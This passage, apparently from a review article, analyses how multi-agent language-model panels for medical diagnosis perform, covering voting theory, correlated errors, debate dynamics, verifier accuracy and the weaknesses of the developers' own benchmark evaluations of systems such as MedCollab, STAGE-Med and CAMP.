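A diagnosis usually has more than two candidates. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that taking the most common answer still works with K possible answers, even if each agent is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer is the most likely single answer. Their guarantee starts when the number of agents exceeds K/Δ², where Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. If chlamydia is the right diagnosis, and each agent picks it 40% of the time and each of three alternatives 20% of the time, the guarantee requires more than 100 agents. Smaller panels would also gain something, but a panel of five is far below that size.

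Voting makes the answer that the model already favours for a case more likely to win. If the backbone model leans towards lupus for the man with painful urination, each extra vote increases the chance that the panel chooses lupus.

### How correlated errors shrink the gain

A benchmark accuracy of 70% is an average over cases, but the calculation above assumes that each agent has a 70% chance of being right on every case. If agents are 95% accurate on the easy half of the cases and 45% accurate on the hard half, their average is still 70%, but they tend to fail on the same cases.

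| Number of agents | Majority accuracy, 70% on every case | Majority accuracy, half the cases at 95% and half at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.9% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.3% |
| Very many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 50% |

The gain from using three agents falls from 8.4 points in the independent panel to 0.9 in the mixed one, where adding more agents makes the results worse. Voting has few errors to correct on the easy cases, and on the hard ones the majority is wrong more often than a single agent. Agreement is also weaker evidence in the mixed panel, where a unanimous vote of three agents is right 85% of the time, compared with 93% in the independent panel.

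Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express the loss as a reduced number of votes. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for identical ones, then N agents are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In the mixed example ρ is about 0.30, so five agents are worth 2.3 votes and a hundred are worth 3.3. The formula comes from an upper bound on the error rate, so it is a rough guide and cannot predict a particular panel's accuracy.

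Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two conditions Condorcet's theorem requires, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. The mixed example shows this tension. On the hard cases, the agents err independently but are no longer competent. Over all the cases, they are competent on average, but their errors are correlated.

The theorem still holds when votes are correlated, provided the average correlation falls to zero as the group grows (Lundberg, 2017). This condition may hold for a crowd of people with varied backgrounds, but it is hard to see why it would hold for a hundred copies of one backbone model.

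Discussion can make agents' votes more dependent on one another. Grofman and colleagues consider voters who follow an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decide for themselves. If three agents are each right 70% of the time alone, their majority is right 78.4% of the time when they vote independently, but 72.1% when two of them copy the third half the time. A shared summary, like the report that MedAgents circulates, could easily have the same effect.

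Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, suggest grouping voters whose errors are correlated into blocs, finding the best rule inside each bloc, and treating each bloc as one voter. For a diagnostic panel, that would mean roughly one vote per backbone model, however many specialists each model plays.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) reports that the errors of language models are strongly correlated. In its debates among three different models on six benchmarks, the minority was right about a quarter of the time when the models disagreed. That figure alone doesn't establish correlation, because the minority would also be right a quarter of the time if independent agents with 75% accuracy split two to one over a two-way choice. It does mean that a method that could tell when the minority is right would recover correct answers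 that a majority vote would miss.

### The best weights for unequal voters

When agents differ in accuracy, a majority vote with equal weights can be less accurate than the best agent alone. Suppose three independent agents have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 on a two-way choice. The majority is right if the strong agent and at least one weak agent are right, which has probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.756. It is also right if the strong agent is wrong and both weak agents are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036. The majority's accuracy is therefore 0.792, compared with 0.9 for the strong agent alone.

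Nitzan and Paroush published the best rule in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman give the same one. Each voter's weight should be

w = log(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds that this voter is right. To see why, suppose some agents vote for diagnosis A and the rest for B. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are the product of p/(1 − p) over A's voters, divided by the same product over B's voters. A is the better choice when those odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so A should win exactly when its supporters' weights add up to more.

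With natural logarithms, an accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20 and an accuracy of 0.6 gives 0.41. Two weak agents together have a weight of 0.81, so they cannot outvote the strong one. An agent with 50% accuracy gets no weight, and one below 50% gets a negative weight because its vote is evidence for the other answer.

Weak voters can still be useful. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A plain majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one strong voter alone, but the weighted vote reaches 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two strong voters decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three breaks the tie when they don't.

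The best weights differ much more than MedCollab's. A voter with accuracy 0.9 should count 5.4 times as much as one with accuracy 0.6, but for two agents whose positions all pass the threshold, one MedCollab update moves their weights apart by a factor of at most 1.27. Even if the inconsistency score tracked accuracy perfectly, the weights would stay too close together for several rounds.

A more basic difficulty is that the agents on a typical panel may not differ in overall accuracy. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority is the best rule when all the voters are equally accurate and independent, and uses this to justify plain voting with a single model. Five specialists played by one backbone model are close to that situation. An infectious disease agent may well be better than an endocrinology agent on a urinary infection, but that advantage depends on the patient,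 so the weights would have to as well.

Estimating accuracies also takes data. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study voters whose accuracy is known only from past answers. For a short record, they use a cautious weight, the share of right answers minus one half. The logarithmic formula would give infinite weight to a voter with three right answers out of three. For a long record, they show how many past answers are enough to bring every estimated weight close to its ideal value. Under their condition, five agents with 70% accuracy would each need about 1,800 questions with known answers to bring all the weights within 0.5 of the ideal with 95% probability. MedQA's English test set has fewer questions than that. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer questions might be enough in practice.

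Grofman and colleagues describe how to estimate voters' accuracy without knowing the correct answers. Over many questions, voters who agree with the majority more often tend to be more accurate, provided that the majority is usually right and the voters err independently. If all but one agent make the same error on a single case, the correct agent would appear the least accurate by this measure.

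### Penalties that come from outcomes

MedCollab's exponential penalty resembles a well-studied learning rule called multiplicative weights. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, by Arora, Hazan and Kale, introduces the rule with a forecaster who predicts each morning whether a share price will rise or fall. The forecaster follows the weighted majority of several advisers, who all start with a weight of 1. Each evening, once the price is known, the forecaster cuts the weight of every adviser who was wrong by a fraction ε.

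The guarantee compares the forecaster with the best adviser. With n advisers, the forecaster's mistakes never exceed

2(1 + ε) × (the best adviser's mistakes) + (2 ln n) / ε.

With five advisers and ε = 0.25, if the best adviser errs 20 times in 1,000 days, the forecaster errs at most 62 times. This bound holds even if the advisers copy one another, and for any pattern of prices, so it is much more robust than Condorcet's result. But it guarantees less, since a forecaster whose advisers are all bad will do badly.

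The exponential version is in *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019), where the update is

new w = w · exp(−η · loss),

with η a fixed step size. The loss compares the adviser's prediction with the true answer, once that answer is known. A diagnostic panel has no true answer to use, only the verifier's opinion on the same case that it is trying to solve. Substituting that opinion for the loss leaves the algebra intact but changes what the theorem guarantees. The panel would be nearly as good as its best agent at pleasing the verifier, which is the same as being right only if the verifier's marks follow the truth.

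The guarantee is also weak when there are few rounds. In the exponential version, the expected number of mistakes after T rounds with n advisers exceeds the best adviser's by at most √(2T ln n). For five advisers and 1,000 rounds, this is about 57 extra mistakes, or fewer than six per hundred rounds. For MedCollab's limit of four rounds, it is 3.6 out of a possible 4, which is almost no guarantee. MedCollab applies all its updates to one case. A hospital could get closer to the theorem's conditions by keeping the weights from one patient to the next and updating them when a culture or biopsy settled the diagnosis.

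### Why discussion may change nothing on average

Weights aside, Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of discussion in which talking doesn't make the agents any more accurate on average.

In their model, an agent's opinion resembles a bag of coloured beads, with one colour per possible answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer is the share of beads in that answer's colour. After each round, the agent adds one bead of the matching colour for every agent's answer, including its own.

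Suppose five agents each start with seven beads for chlamydia, the right answer, and three for lupus, so each has a 70% chance of answering chlamydia. If four of them do, every bag then holds 11 chlamydia beads out of 15, and the belief in chlamydia rises to 73%. If only two do, it falls to 60%. On average 3.5 of the five answers are chlamydia, so the expected belief after the round is (7 + 3.5)/15, or 70%, the same as before. In every later round, too, the expected belief after the round equals the belief before it. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

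The result depends on strong assumptions. An agent's belief must equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, which is true if the agents are identical and all hear one another. The agents must also respond only to the number of votes for each answer, regardless of how good the arguments are, whereas real agents read the arguments.

Each agent's expected belief stays at 70%, but the accuracy of the panel's vote falls from 83.7%. After one round of beads, all five agents have the same bag, so their next answers reflect the same lucky or unlucky draw. Across all possible draws, the vote after discussion is right 82.6% of the time. If the agents begin with only 0.7 and 0.3 of a bead, so that the others' answers far outweigh their own opinion, it is right 78.0% of the time. In this model, discussion makes the vote slightly worse, and the loss grows as agents give way more easily.

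Choi and colleagues compared the neutral model with real debates among five agents. The agents' mean accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. On professional medicine questions, one of the seven tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.4% alone and 82.0% with a plain vote of five. Voting after debate scored 78.7% in the two-round setting and 74.6% in the five-round setting. Debates in which a central agent combined the others' replies did worse still, at 58.5% for five rounds, so a central agent can lower accuracy, which the neutral model doesn't allow for.

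Another small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, fitted the prediction less well. On the medicine questions it scored 79.4% with a plain vote and 80.5% after debate. When its agents had different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, the vote scored 82.4% and the best debate 84.2%. These differences are only a few questions, but they favour debate, and medical panels use role prompts.

### Conditions under which discussion helps

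The neutral result no longer holds if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* uses this in its proof about stated confidence, which keeps the bead model but has each answer add beads in proportion to the agent's confidence.

In the example, suppose right answers add 1.2 beads and wrong ones 0.8. The expected belief in chlamydia then rises from 70% to 72.6% in one round. If the weights are reversed, it falls to 67.3%. The argument is not specific to confidence, so weighting answers by a verifier's score could help or harm in the same way.

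The models in that paper needed extra training to state confidence that tracks accuracy and to use the confidence stated in one another's answers. On professional medicine questions, debate with this training beat a plain vote by about one point for both small models.

Liu and colleagues add to the bead model an agent's own judgement after reading the arguments, which they call private critique. The agent adds extra beads according to this judgement. Expected belief in the right answer rises if the critique gives that answer a larger share than the agent's present belief does. If an agent with ten beads adds five for its peers' answers and five for its critique, and 80% of the critique beads go to chlamydia, the expected belief rises from 70% to 72.5%. The gains shrink as the bag fills, because each new bead changes the proportions less. Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar material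 and their answers become more correlated. Liu and colleagues offer this as the reason debates often improve for a round or two and then decline.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, go further and prove that debate beats the initial majority vote under certain conditions. In their model, agents are unsure which reading of a problem is right. For the man with painful urination, one reading is an infection caught in Cancun and another is an autoimmune disease that runs in his family. The right reading must produce right answers more often than any other and must fit the case better. Every agent must give it some chance at the start, and the replies must be independent of one another once the reading is fixed. At least one opening reply must also clearly come from the right reading.

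Each agent then updates its beliefs according to how likely every reply would be under each reading. This is a demanding assumption, because an agent that can do it can already recognise a good argument. One good opening reply also doesn't guarantee that the panel reaches the right diagnosis. Suppose the lone chlamydia reply is five times as likely under the infection reading, and each of four lupus replies is twice as likely under the autoimmune reading. The replies then favour lupus by 16 to 5, and chlamydia wins only if the patient's file favours it by more than 3.2 to 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or strong shared biases would violate their independence condition, so panels that share one backbone model will struggle to meet it.

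Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, point out that the results of Choi and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues are compatible, because debate is neutral when the agents are interchangeable and helps when one of them brings something better that the others can recognise. They therefore let one leading agent answer alone and consult others only when it is unsure. They prove that the gain is at least the product of three numbers: how often the leader is unsure, how often a consulted agent then has the right idea, and how much seeing that idea raises the leader's chance of being right. For example, if these are 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, the gain is at least 3 points. The proof also assumes that consultation does no harm when nobody has the right idea.

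### How good the checker has to be

Choi and colleagues also used an answer key to identify agents that had given the right answer, and froze those agents so that they could not change it in later rounds. On the medicine questions, this raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds from 80.5% to 89.0%. The gain is an upper limit, because the answer key also protected lucky guesses. They then used the majority's opinion in place of the answer key, either freezing agents that agreed with it or having agents adopt it 30% of the time. Accuracy was 80.9% and 79.8%, respectively, so the majority's opinion was almost useless as a substitute for the answer key on these questions.

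To improve on a majority vote, a verifier must be more accurate on disputed cases than an agent is on average. For example, when three independent agents, each 70% accurate, split two to one over two diagnoses, the majority is right 70% of the time. If a verifier then makes the final choice between the two diagnoses and is right with probability v, it corrects the majority in 0.3 × v of the split cases and introduces an error in 0.7 × (1 − v) of them. The panel gains only if v is above 0.7. That may be hard for a verifier that shares the agents' backbone model, and so their blind spots.

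With He's figure of one right minority in four, the break-even point is 75%. He tested a language model as judge of such disputes, and it lowered accuracy overall, although it recovered more right minorities than a small conventional classifier trained on features of the debate logs. The classifier overturned the majority less often, its reversals were right 81.2% of the time, and it improved accuracy on all six benchmarks.

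A verifier can also look accurate without being any use for weighting. If it gave every agent 0.95 on easy cases and 0.75 on hard ones, its scores would separate right answers from wrong ones quite well over a whole benchmark, and a clinician might use them to decide which cases to check. But on any one patient all the agents would have the same weight, so the vote would come out as if there were no penalties. For the penalties to improve a diagnosis, the agent with the higher inconsistency score must usually be the one that is wrong about that patient.

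## What the developers' own tests show

Experiments are needed to measure how often an inconsistency score identifies the agent that is wrong about a patient, and most published experiments on panels come from the teams that built the panels.

### MedCollab and its own backbone model

Zhan and colleagues tested MedCollab on the 1,500 ClinicalBench cases and on 983 cases from MIMIC-IV. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro first sorted the MIMIC-IV records into the ClinicalBench format. Two physicians then reviewed a tenth of the cases and found no additions that broke the model's instructions. An answer counted as correct if the report's primary diagnosis matched the first diagnosis in the reference, allowing for synonyms. The panel and the single-model baseline both ran on GPT-4o.

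| Run | Accuracy on ClinicalBench | Accuracy on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 65.5% | 53.4% |
| MedCollab | 76.9% | 57.7% |
| MedCollab without logic auditing | 49.7% | 41.5% |
| MedCollab without disease chains | 52.9% | 40.2% |

MedCollab's full panel beat the single model by 11.4 percentage points on ClinicalBench, or about 171 more correct diagnoses, which is far too many to be explained by chance. On MIMIC-IV the gain was 4.3 points, or about 42 cases. The best single model there, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 55.0%, about 27 cases fewer than MedCollab. Zhan and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

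GPT-4o alone gets one call per case. Zhan and colleagues don't report how many MedCollab makes, but their description implies a dozen or more for recruiting, arguing, verifying and writing the report. They didn't include self-consistency, so no run of GPT-4o alone had a comparable budget. They also didn't test GPT-4o with the verifier but without the panel, where one call would propose several diagnoses and the verifier would choose among them. The 11.4-point difference therefore measures the effect of the whole system, including the extra calls and the PubMed articles.

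### What happened without the audit

Zhan and colleagues call the verifier's work logic auditing. When they removed it, accuracy fell to 15.8 points below GPT-4o alone on ClinicalBench and 11.9 points below on MIMIC-IV. They conclude that auditing makes the specialists' reasoning more consistent, but their result also means that five specialists without an auditor did much worse than GPT-4o alone.

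One possible reason is that the panel lowers accuracy and the audit restores it. Each specialist looks for a condition in its own field and may find one that is real but isn't the reason for the visit, like the diabetes of the man with painful urination. A panel that collects five such proposals has more ways to pick the wrong primary diagnosis than a single model that reads the whole file and names one disease. If so, most of the 27 points that auditing adds on ClinicalBench only recover accuracy that the panel lost.

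The other possibility is that removing the audit breaks the program. The verifier supplies the scores for accepting positions, choosing between chains and updating weights. Without it, the panel has no stated way to choose a diagnosis, and Zhan and colleagues don't say what they put in its place. The second ablation, which removed the disease chains, lowered the ClinicalBench score by 24.0 points, nearly as much as removing the audit. If the two parts contributed separately, the panel without either would score about 26%, which is hard to believe for a system running on GPT-4o. More probably, both ablations disable the same step, the choice of the primary diagnosis.

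The scores for treatment plans also fit this explanation. Zhan and colleagues compared each plan with the reference using RaTEScore, an automatic measure of how well the medical terms in two texts match. On ClinicalBench, the full panel scored 37.6 and the panel without auditing scored 37.5. A system that gets the disease wrong in an extra 27% of cases should propose worse treatment. Either RaTEScore is too coarse to show the difference, or the panel without auditing still wrote about the right disease somewhere in its report but named another as the primary diagnosis.

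The developers did not test the system with only the weighting turned off. They could have done this by setting the penalty coefficient λ to 0, which would keep every agent's weight the same and leave the threshold and link scores in place. Without that test, the results provide no evidence that reducing the influence of inconsistent agents improves diagnosis.

### Two versions with the same figures

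Zhan and colleagues reported 595 MIMIC-IV cases and the update that multiplies weights by (1 − λσ) in the first version of their paper, but 983 cases and the exponential update in the fourth. The accuracy and ablation figures are the same in both versions, without explanation. They may have corrected their description of runs that had not changed, or they may have revised the method and the case count without replacing the tables. A reader cannot tell which update rule or which set of MIMIC-IV cases produced the results.

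Zhan and colleagues also scored the quality of the written reports in a sample of 144 ClinicalBench and 160 MIMIC-IV cases. In each hospital department, two chief physicians rated two cases and explained their ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then used those examples to score the remaining cases, which made up most of the sample. On a scale from 1 to 5 for medical correctness, MedCollab scored 4.81 on ClinicalBench and 4.66 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 3.83 and 3.32 for GPT-4o alone.

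Zhan and colleagues don't report how closely the model's scores agree with physicians' scores on cases outside the examples. The panel from *ClinicalLab* was 51.6% accurate on MIMIC-IV, slightly below GPT-4o alone, but the model gave it 4.41 for medical correctness. The scores may depend more on how thorough a report is than on whether its diagnosis is correct, although they come from a smaller sample than the accuracy figures.

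### Seven rounds on 570 cases

In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn and colleagues asked for a list of plausible diagnoses instead of a single disease. They used 570 case descriptions with a median length of 120 words. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, took these cases from medical books and MedQA, removed the answer options and had physicians list the possible diagnoses, 4.6 per case on average. The physicians didn't rank the diagnoses, so a test can only measure how much the system's list overlaps with theirs. Recall is the share of the physicians' diagnoses that appear on the system's list. Precision is the share of the system's diagnoses that appear on the physicians' list. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

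The backbone model first invents five specialists to suit the case. The panel then works through seven rounds:

1. Each agent assesses the case from its specialty and rates its own relevance.
2. Each agent considers which symptoms need treatment before a specialist sees the patient.
3. Each agent writes its own list of diagnoses.
4. The panel merges the lists and removes duplicates.
5. The agents debate in three steps. They support, challenge or stay neutral on every diagnosis, then question one another's proposals, then answer the challenges and state what they have changed.
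6. Each agent ranks the diagnoses, and the panel adds up the points with the credibility weights.
7. The agents look for life-threatening conditions that the panel may have missed.

Recall rose by 4 to 12 points on seven of the eight backbone models. It fell by 3.7 points on the smallest, a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Coburn and colleagues think this model has too little medical knowledge to reject weak proposals from the other agents. They ran the panel on only 100 cases for four of the other models. One of these, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, had the largest gain, 12.3 points, but its baseline covers all 570 cases.

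Part of the gain in recall comes from longer lists, which include more of the right diagnoses. Precision fell for five of the eight models, and F1 rose for four and fell for four. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, recall rose by 12.0 points and precision fell by 7.1. Recall divided by precision gives the approximate length of the system's list relative to the physicians', and by that estimate GPT-5.4 nano listed about five diagnoses alone and about eight as a panel. Coburn and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-5.4 nano alone would find as many correct diagnoses if the prompt asked for eight.

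The result was better on a larger Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, where recall and precision both rose. Coburn and colleagues ran their controls on this model.

| Procedure on Qwen2.5 32B | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, one list | 53.1% | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| 35 independent lists, majority vote | 53.7% | 40.3% | 45.4% |
| 35 independent lists, a model as judge | 49.9% | 44.7% | 46.5% |
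| Seven rounds with one agent | 47.6% | 58.0% | 50.9% |
| Seven rounds with three agents | 56.2% | 53.3% | 52.9% |
| Seven rounds with five agents | 60.7% | 50.9% | 53.1% |

The control's 35 lists match five agents working for seven rounds. Zhan and colleagues left out this kind of control. The panel beat the control by 7.0 points in recall and 7.7 in F1, but the budgets are only roughly equal because the debate has three steps and the panel's agents read more text.

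However, the control may be weaker than it should be. A vote over many lists should raise precision by dropping diagnoses that appear only once or twice, but here precision fell by almost seven points. By the same estimate of length, the vote returned about six diagnoses per case, one more than the single model. Coburn and colleagues don't say how many votes a diagnosis needed to stay on the list, and a stricter rule might have produced a stronger control.

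A single agent that went through the seven rounds gained 1.6 points of F1 over the plain baseline, so some of the benefit doesn't need a panel. Five agents gained 3.8 points. Three agents scored within 0.2 points of five, so most of the additional gain came from adding the second and third agents.

### Hard cases, easy cases and correlated errors

Coburn and colleagues also divided the cases into quarters by how well the single model had done. The panel raised F1 from 21.2% to 36.3% in the worst quarter, but precision fell by 8.3 points in the best quarter, which they describe as almost overthinking. Across four of the models, the single model missed all of the physicians' diagnoses in 89 cases on average, and the panel found at least one in 48 of these.

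The single model's own score defines which cases are hard, so the worst quarter includes cases where it was unlucky. A second run of the same model would also tend to improve on those cases and do worse on the ones where the first run was lucky. Coburn and colleagues don't report the quarters for a repeated single run, which would show how much of the pattern is chance. Their results therefore don't establish that a clinic should use a panel for hard cases only. With the smallest model, the panel and the single model each found diagnoses the other missed. The panel recovered 70 in cases where the single model had found none, but found none in 159 other cases, where the single model had recovered 122.

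There is better evidence that discussion matters on difficult cases. With the 32-billion-parameter model, 7% of the panel's correct diagnoses in the easiest quarter of cases entered the consensus during the debate. The share was 19% in the hardest quarter and 36% in cases where the single model had found no correct diagnosis. The debate therefore added correct diagnoses that the agents' first lists had not established.

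Coburn and colleagues also measured the correlation between the agents' errors, which few developers do. On the same model, it was 0.69 between agents with the same role and temperature, and 0.65 between agents with different roles at the same temperature, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. By Liu and colleagues' formula for the effective number of votes, five agents are equivalent to 1.33 independent votes at the higher correlation and 1.39 at the lower one. Role prompts therefore did almost nothing to make the votes more independent. This is consistent with the gain in recall, because on an open list an agent can help by adding a diagnosis that the others missed, without outvoting them.

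Coburn and colleagues describe a planned test of whether the panel can withstand unreliable agents. In 200 cases, they would add scripted agents that always propose a wrong diagnosis and vote for it. They report no results.

### Dividing the search for evidence

Agents that read the same file can differ only in how they interpret it. *STAGE-Med* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents different evidence to look for. Each of 500 MIMIC-IV cases starts with only the patient's main complaint, age and other basic details. The agents ask questions or order tests, and an examiner agent answers from the first day of the hospital record. If the hospital never performed a test, the examiner tells the agents so.

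Three agents work as a council. One may only ask about the patient's history, another may only order laboratory tests, and another only imaging. They share their findings and a running list of five diagnoses. A fourth agent works independently of the council and may ask for anything. Each agent has six steps. The system then merges the council's list with the fourth agent's by giving each diagnosis

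1 / (60 + its rank)

for each list on which it appears, and adding the two numbers. A diagnosis in fifth place on both lists gets 2/65, or 0.031, while one that is first on a single list gets 1/61, or 0.016. Any diagnosis on both lists therefore beats any diagnosis on only one. A lone correct agent is at a disadvantage here too, though its diagnosis can still reach the final list of five.

Li and colleagues count a case as correct if any of the five diagnoses shares the first three characters of its billing code with the hospital's principal diagnosis. All the systems ran on Qwen2.5 72B. The table gives the number of tokens (word-pieces) each system read and wrote.

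| System | Correct category in the top five | Word-pieces per case |
|---|---|---|
| One call that sees only the initial complaint | 20.8% | 318 |
| One agent, six steps | 26.2% | 12,347 |
| Three unrestricted agents, six steps each | 26.0% | 36,895 |
| Three unrestricted agents, 24 steps each | 29.6% | 162,565 |
| Four unrestricted agents, six steps each | 29.8% | 49,193 |
| MedAgents, adapted to ask questions | 23.4% | 21,962 |
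| STAGE-Med | 33.8% | 26,583 |

The unrestricted teams are a useful control for the amount of text used. A team of three used almost exactly three times as much text as one agent, and Li and colleagues merged the agents' lists with the same ranking formula, so the teams are close to running one agent several times and pooling the answers. The team of three did no better than one agent. STAGE-Med beat the team of four by 4.0 points, or 20 cases, with 46% less text. Only STAGE-Med was right in 36 cases and only the team of four in 16, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

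Separating the roles mattered less than combining two differently organised searches. The council alone reached 28.8% and the fourth agent alone 25.8%, both below the team of four unrestricted agents. Only the merged list beat every control. A panel that receives a finished case file cannot gain by combining searches. STAGE-Med has no verifier and no weights, and its agents don't debate, so its gain is not evidence for inconsistency penalties.

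Li and colleagues report that STAGE-Med improved on earlier methods by an average of 27%. This is a relative improvement in a score that also gives half credit for a broader category. STAGE-Med still missed the correct category in two out of three cases.

### Letting specialists abstain

In voting theory, an agent's weight should depend on both the agent and the patient, and one simple way to achieve this is to let agents abstain. Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026) built a panel called CAMP on this idea in *One Panel Does Not Fit All*. An agent acting as the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, makes a first judgement and recruits three specialists for the case. Each specialist votes keep, refuse or neutral on every candidate diagnosis and quotes evidence from the file. For the man with painful urination, an endocrinology agent could vote neutral on chlamydia and still vote to keep or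 refuse complications of diabetes.

If the specialists who take a side agree, and outnumber those who abstain, their decision stands. If too many abstain, the attending agent's first judgement stands. If some vote to keep a diagnosis and others to refuse it, the attending agent reads their arguments and decides, even if that means overruling the majority. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, two specialists voted to refuse mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no fever or abscess. An infectious disease agent voted to keep it because of local redness and swelling. The attending agent sided with the minority and was right. Lu and colleagues don't report how often such reversals were right, so their results don't show whether the arbitration does better than the majority on disputed diagnoses.

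The developers tested CAMP on 2,000 MIMIC-IV discharge notes with the diagnoses masked. Each case has 6 to 12 options, of which one to three are correct. On Llama 3.1 70B, the panel's F1 was 87.5, compared with 78.7 for a single call. On GPT-5.4, the strongest backbone model, the panel's F1 was 91.3, compared with 90.0 for a single call. The panel got every diagnosis right in 75.65% of cases and the single call in 74.65%, a difference of 20 cases. On Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, CAMP came third, behind MedAgents and a method in which one agent attacks the others' proposals.

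Lu and colleagues report costs for Llama:

| Procedure on Llama 3.1 70B | F1 | Word-pieces per case |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 78.7 | 1,908 |
| Self-consistency, ten runs | 78.9 | 19,079 |
| Majority vote | 85.8 | 6,252 |
| MedAgents | 82.8 | 19,721 |
| CAMP | 87.5 | 15,458 |

The developers conclude that repeated sampling doesn't help, but they ran every call at temperature 0, which is probably why self-consistency scored almost the same as a single call. Their test is weak evidence about self-consistency as people normally use it, with answers that vary between samples.

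The majority vote's gain of 7.2 points is harder to explain, because at temperature 0 its agents should also nearly agree. The most likely cause is the prompt. The single-call prompt asks the model to select diagnoses from the list, whereas the voting prompt asks each agent to decide on every candidate and remove those with weak evidence. Lu and colleagues don't report a single call with the voting prompt, which would have shown whether this explanation is right. If the prompt is the cause, CAMP's specialists and arbitration added 1.7 points on Llama while using about two and a half times as much text. But the voting prompt didn't help every model, since the majority vote scored below a single call on Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

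Lu and colleagues also tested different numbers of specialists on 200 cases. F1 was 64.8 with one specialist, 69.0 with three, and between 67 and 69 with four to seven. All these scores are far below the 87.5 that the same model got on the full set, and the researchers don't explain why.

### Why a system does best in its own paper

In its own paper, every new system described here beat a single call to its backbone model on at least one measure. This is common in research on methods. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) argues that comparisons in papers that introduce a method are often too favourable to it, partly because researchers may look for data on which their method wins. Competing methods also tend to get less attention than in a neutral study.

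Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tested whether biostatistical methods perform better in the papers that introduce them. They took two methods for sorting cancers into subtypes and two for finding genes whose activity differs between groups. For each pair, they reproduced the published results and then tested each method with the other paper's data, competitors and measures. Three of the four methods did worse under the other paper's design, mainly because the data differed. The researchers don't attribute this to bias alone, because authors also know their own method best and may have designed it for a different kind of problem.

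The papers on panels contain similar reversals. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the panel that Yan and colleagues built alongside ClinicalBench beat GPT-4o alone on ClinicalBench, by 68.7% to 65.5%, but lost to it on MIMIC-IV. MedLA gained 6 points on MedQA in its own paper, but scored below GPT-4o alone on both ClinicalBench and MIMIC-IV after Zhan and colleagues adapted it from multiple-choice questions. MedAgents beat a single call by about four points on two of Lu and colleagues' backbone models and did slightly worse than a single call on another. Li and colleagues' test required MedAgents to gather evidence. On the three-character category, it narrowly beat a call that saw only the initial complaint, but it lost to that call on the broader category.

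Even the tests on MIMIC-IV measure different abilities. Zhan and colleagues required the exact primary diagnosis, while Li and colleagues required only that the correct category appear among five guesses. Lu and colleagues supplied the options, kept only patients with at most three final diagnoses, and excluded cases where the patient's history revealed too much about the diagnosis. The 57.7% for MedCollab, the 33.8% for STAGE-Med and the F1 of 87.5 for CAMP therefore do not show which panel is best.

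Developers can show convincingly that a procedure beats its own backbone model on the same cases and at a similar cost. Li and colleagues come closest to showing this, and Coburn and colleagues make a serious attempt. Ablations are less reliable evidence that a particular part helps, because developers adjust the prompts and thresholds to suit the full system and then remove a part without readjusting the rest. MedCollab's panel without its audit might have scored well above 49.7% if Zhan and colleagues had spent as long tuning it as they spent on the published version.

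## Whether a verifier can recognise unreliable medical reasoning

MedCollab's penalties rest on the assumption that poorly supported or contradictory arguments usually come with wrong diagnoses, but its developers didn't test this. Other researchers have measured how often right answers come with bad reasons and how well language models spot faults in medical reasoning.

### Four combinations of argument and diagnosis

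An agent can reach a right or wrong diagnosis through a sound or flawed argument. The case of the man with painful urination can illustrate all four combinations.

| Argument | Diagnosis | Example | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | Chlamydia, because he had unprotected sex and the urine culture is negative | The agent keeps its influence, as it should |
| Sounds convincing | Wrong | Bladder infection, because he has diabetes and white cells in his urine | The agent keeps its influence although it is wrong |
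| Flawed | Right | Chlamydia, because his mother has rheumatoid arthritis | The agent loses influence although it is right |
| Flawed | Wrong | Lupus, because his mother has rheumatoid arthritis | The agent loses influence, as it should |

The penalty fails when the argument for a wrong diagnosis is convincing or the argument for the right one is flawed. It does the most damage when several agents argue fluently for the wrong disease and one agent argues clumsily for the right one. The penalty then strengthens a majority that would have won a plain vote anyway.

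### Correct answers with faulty reasons

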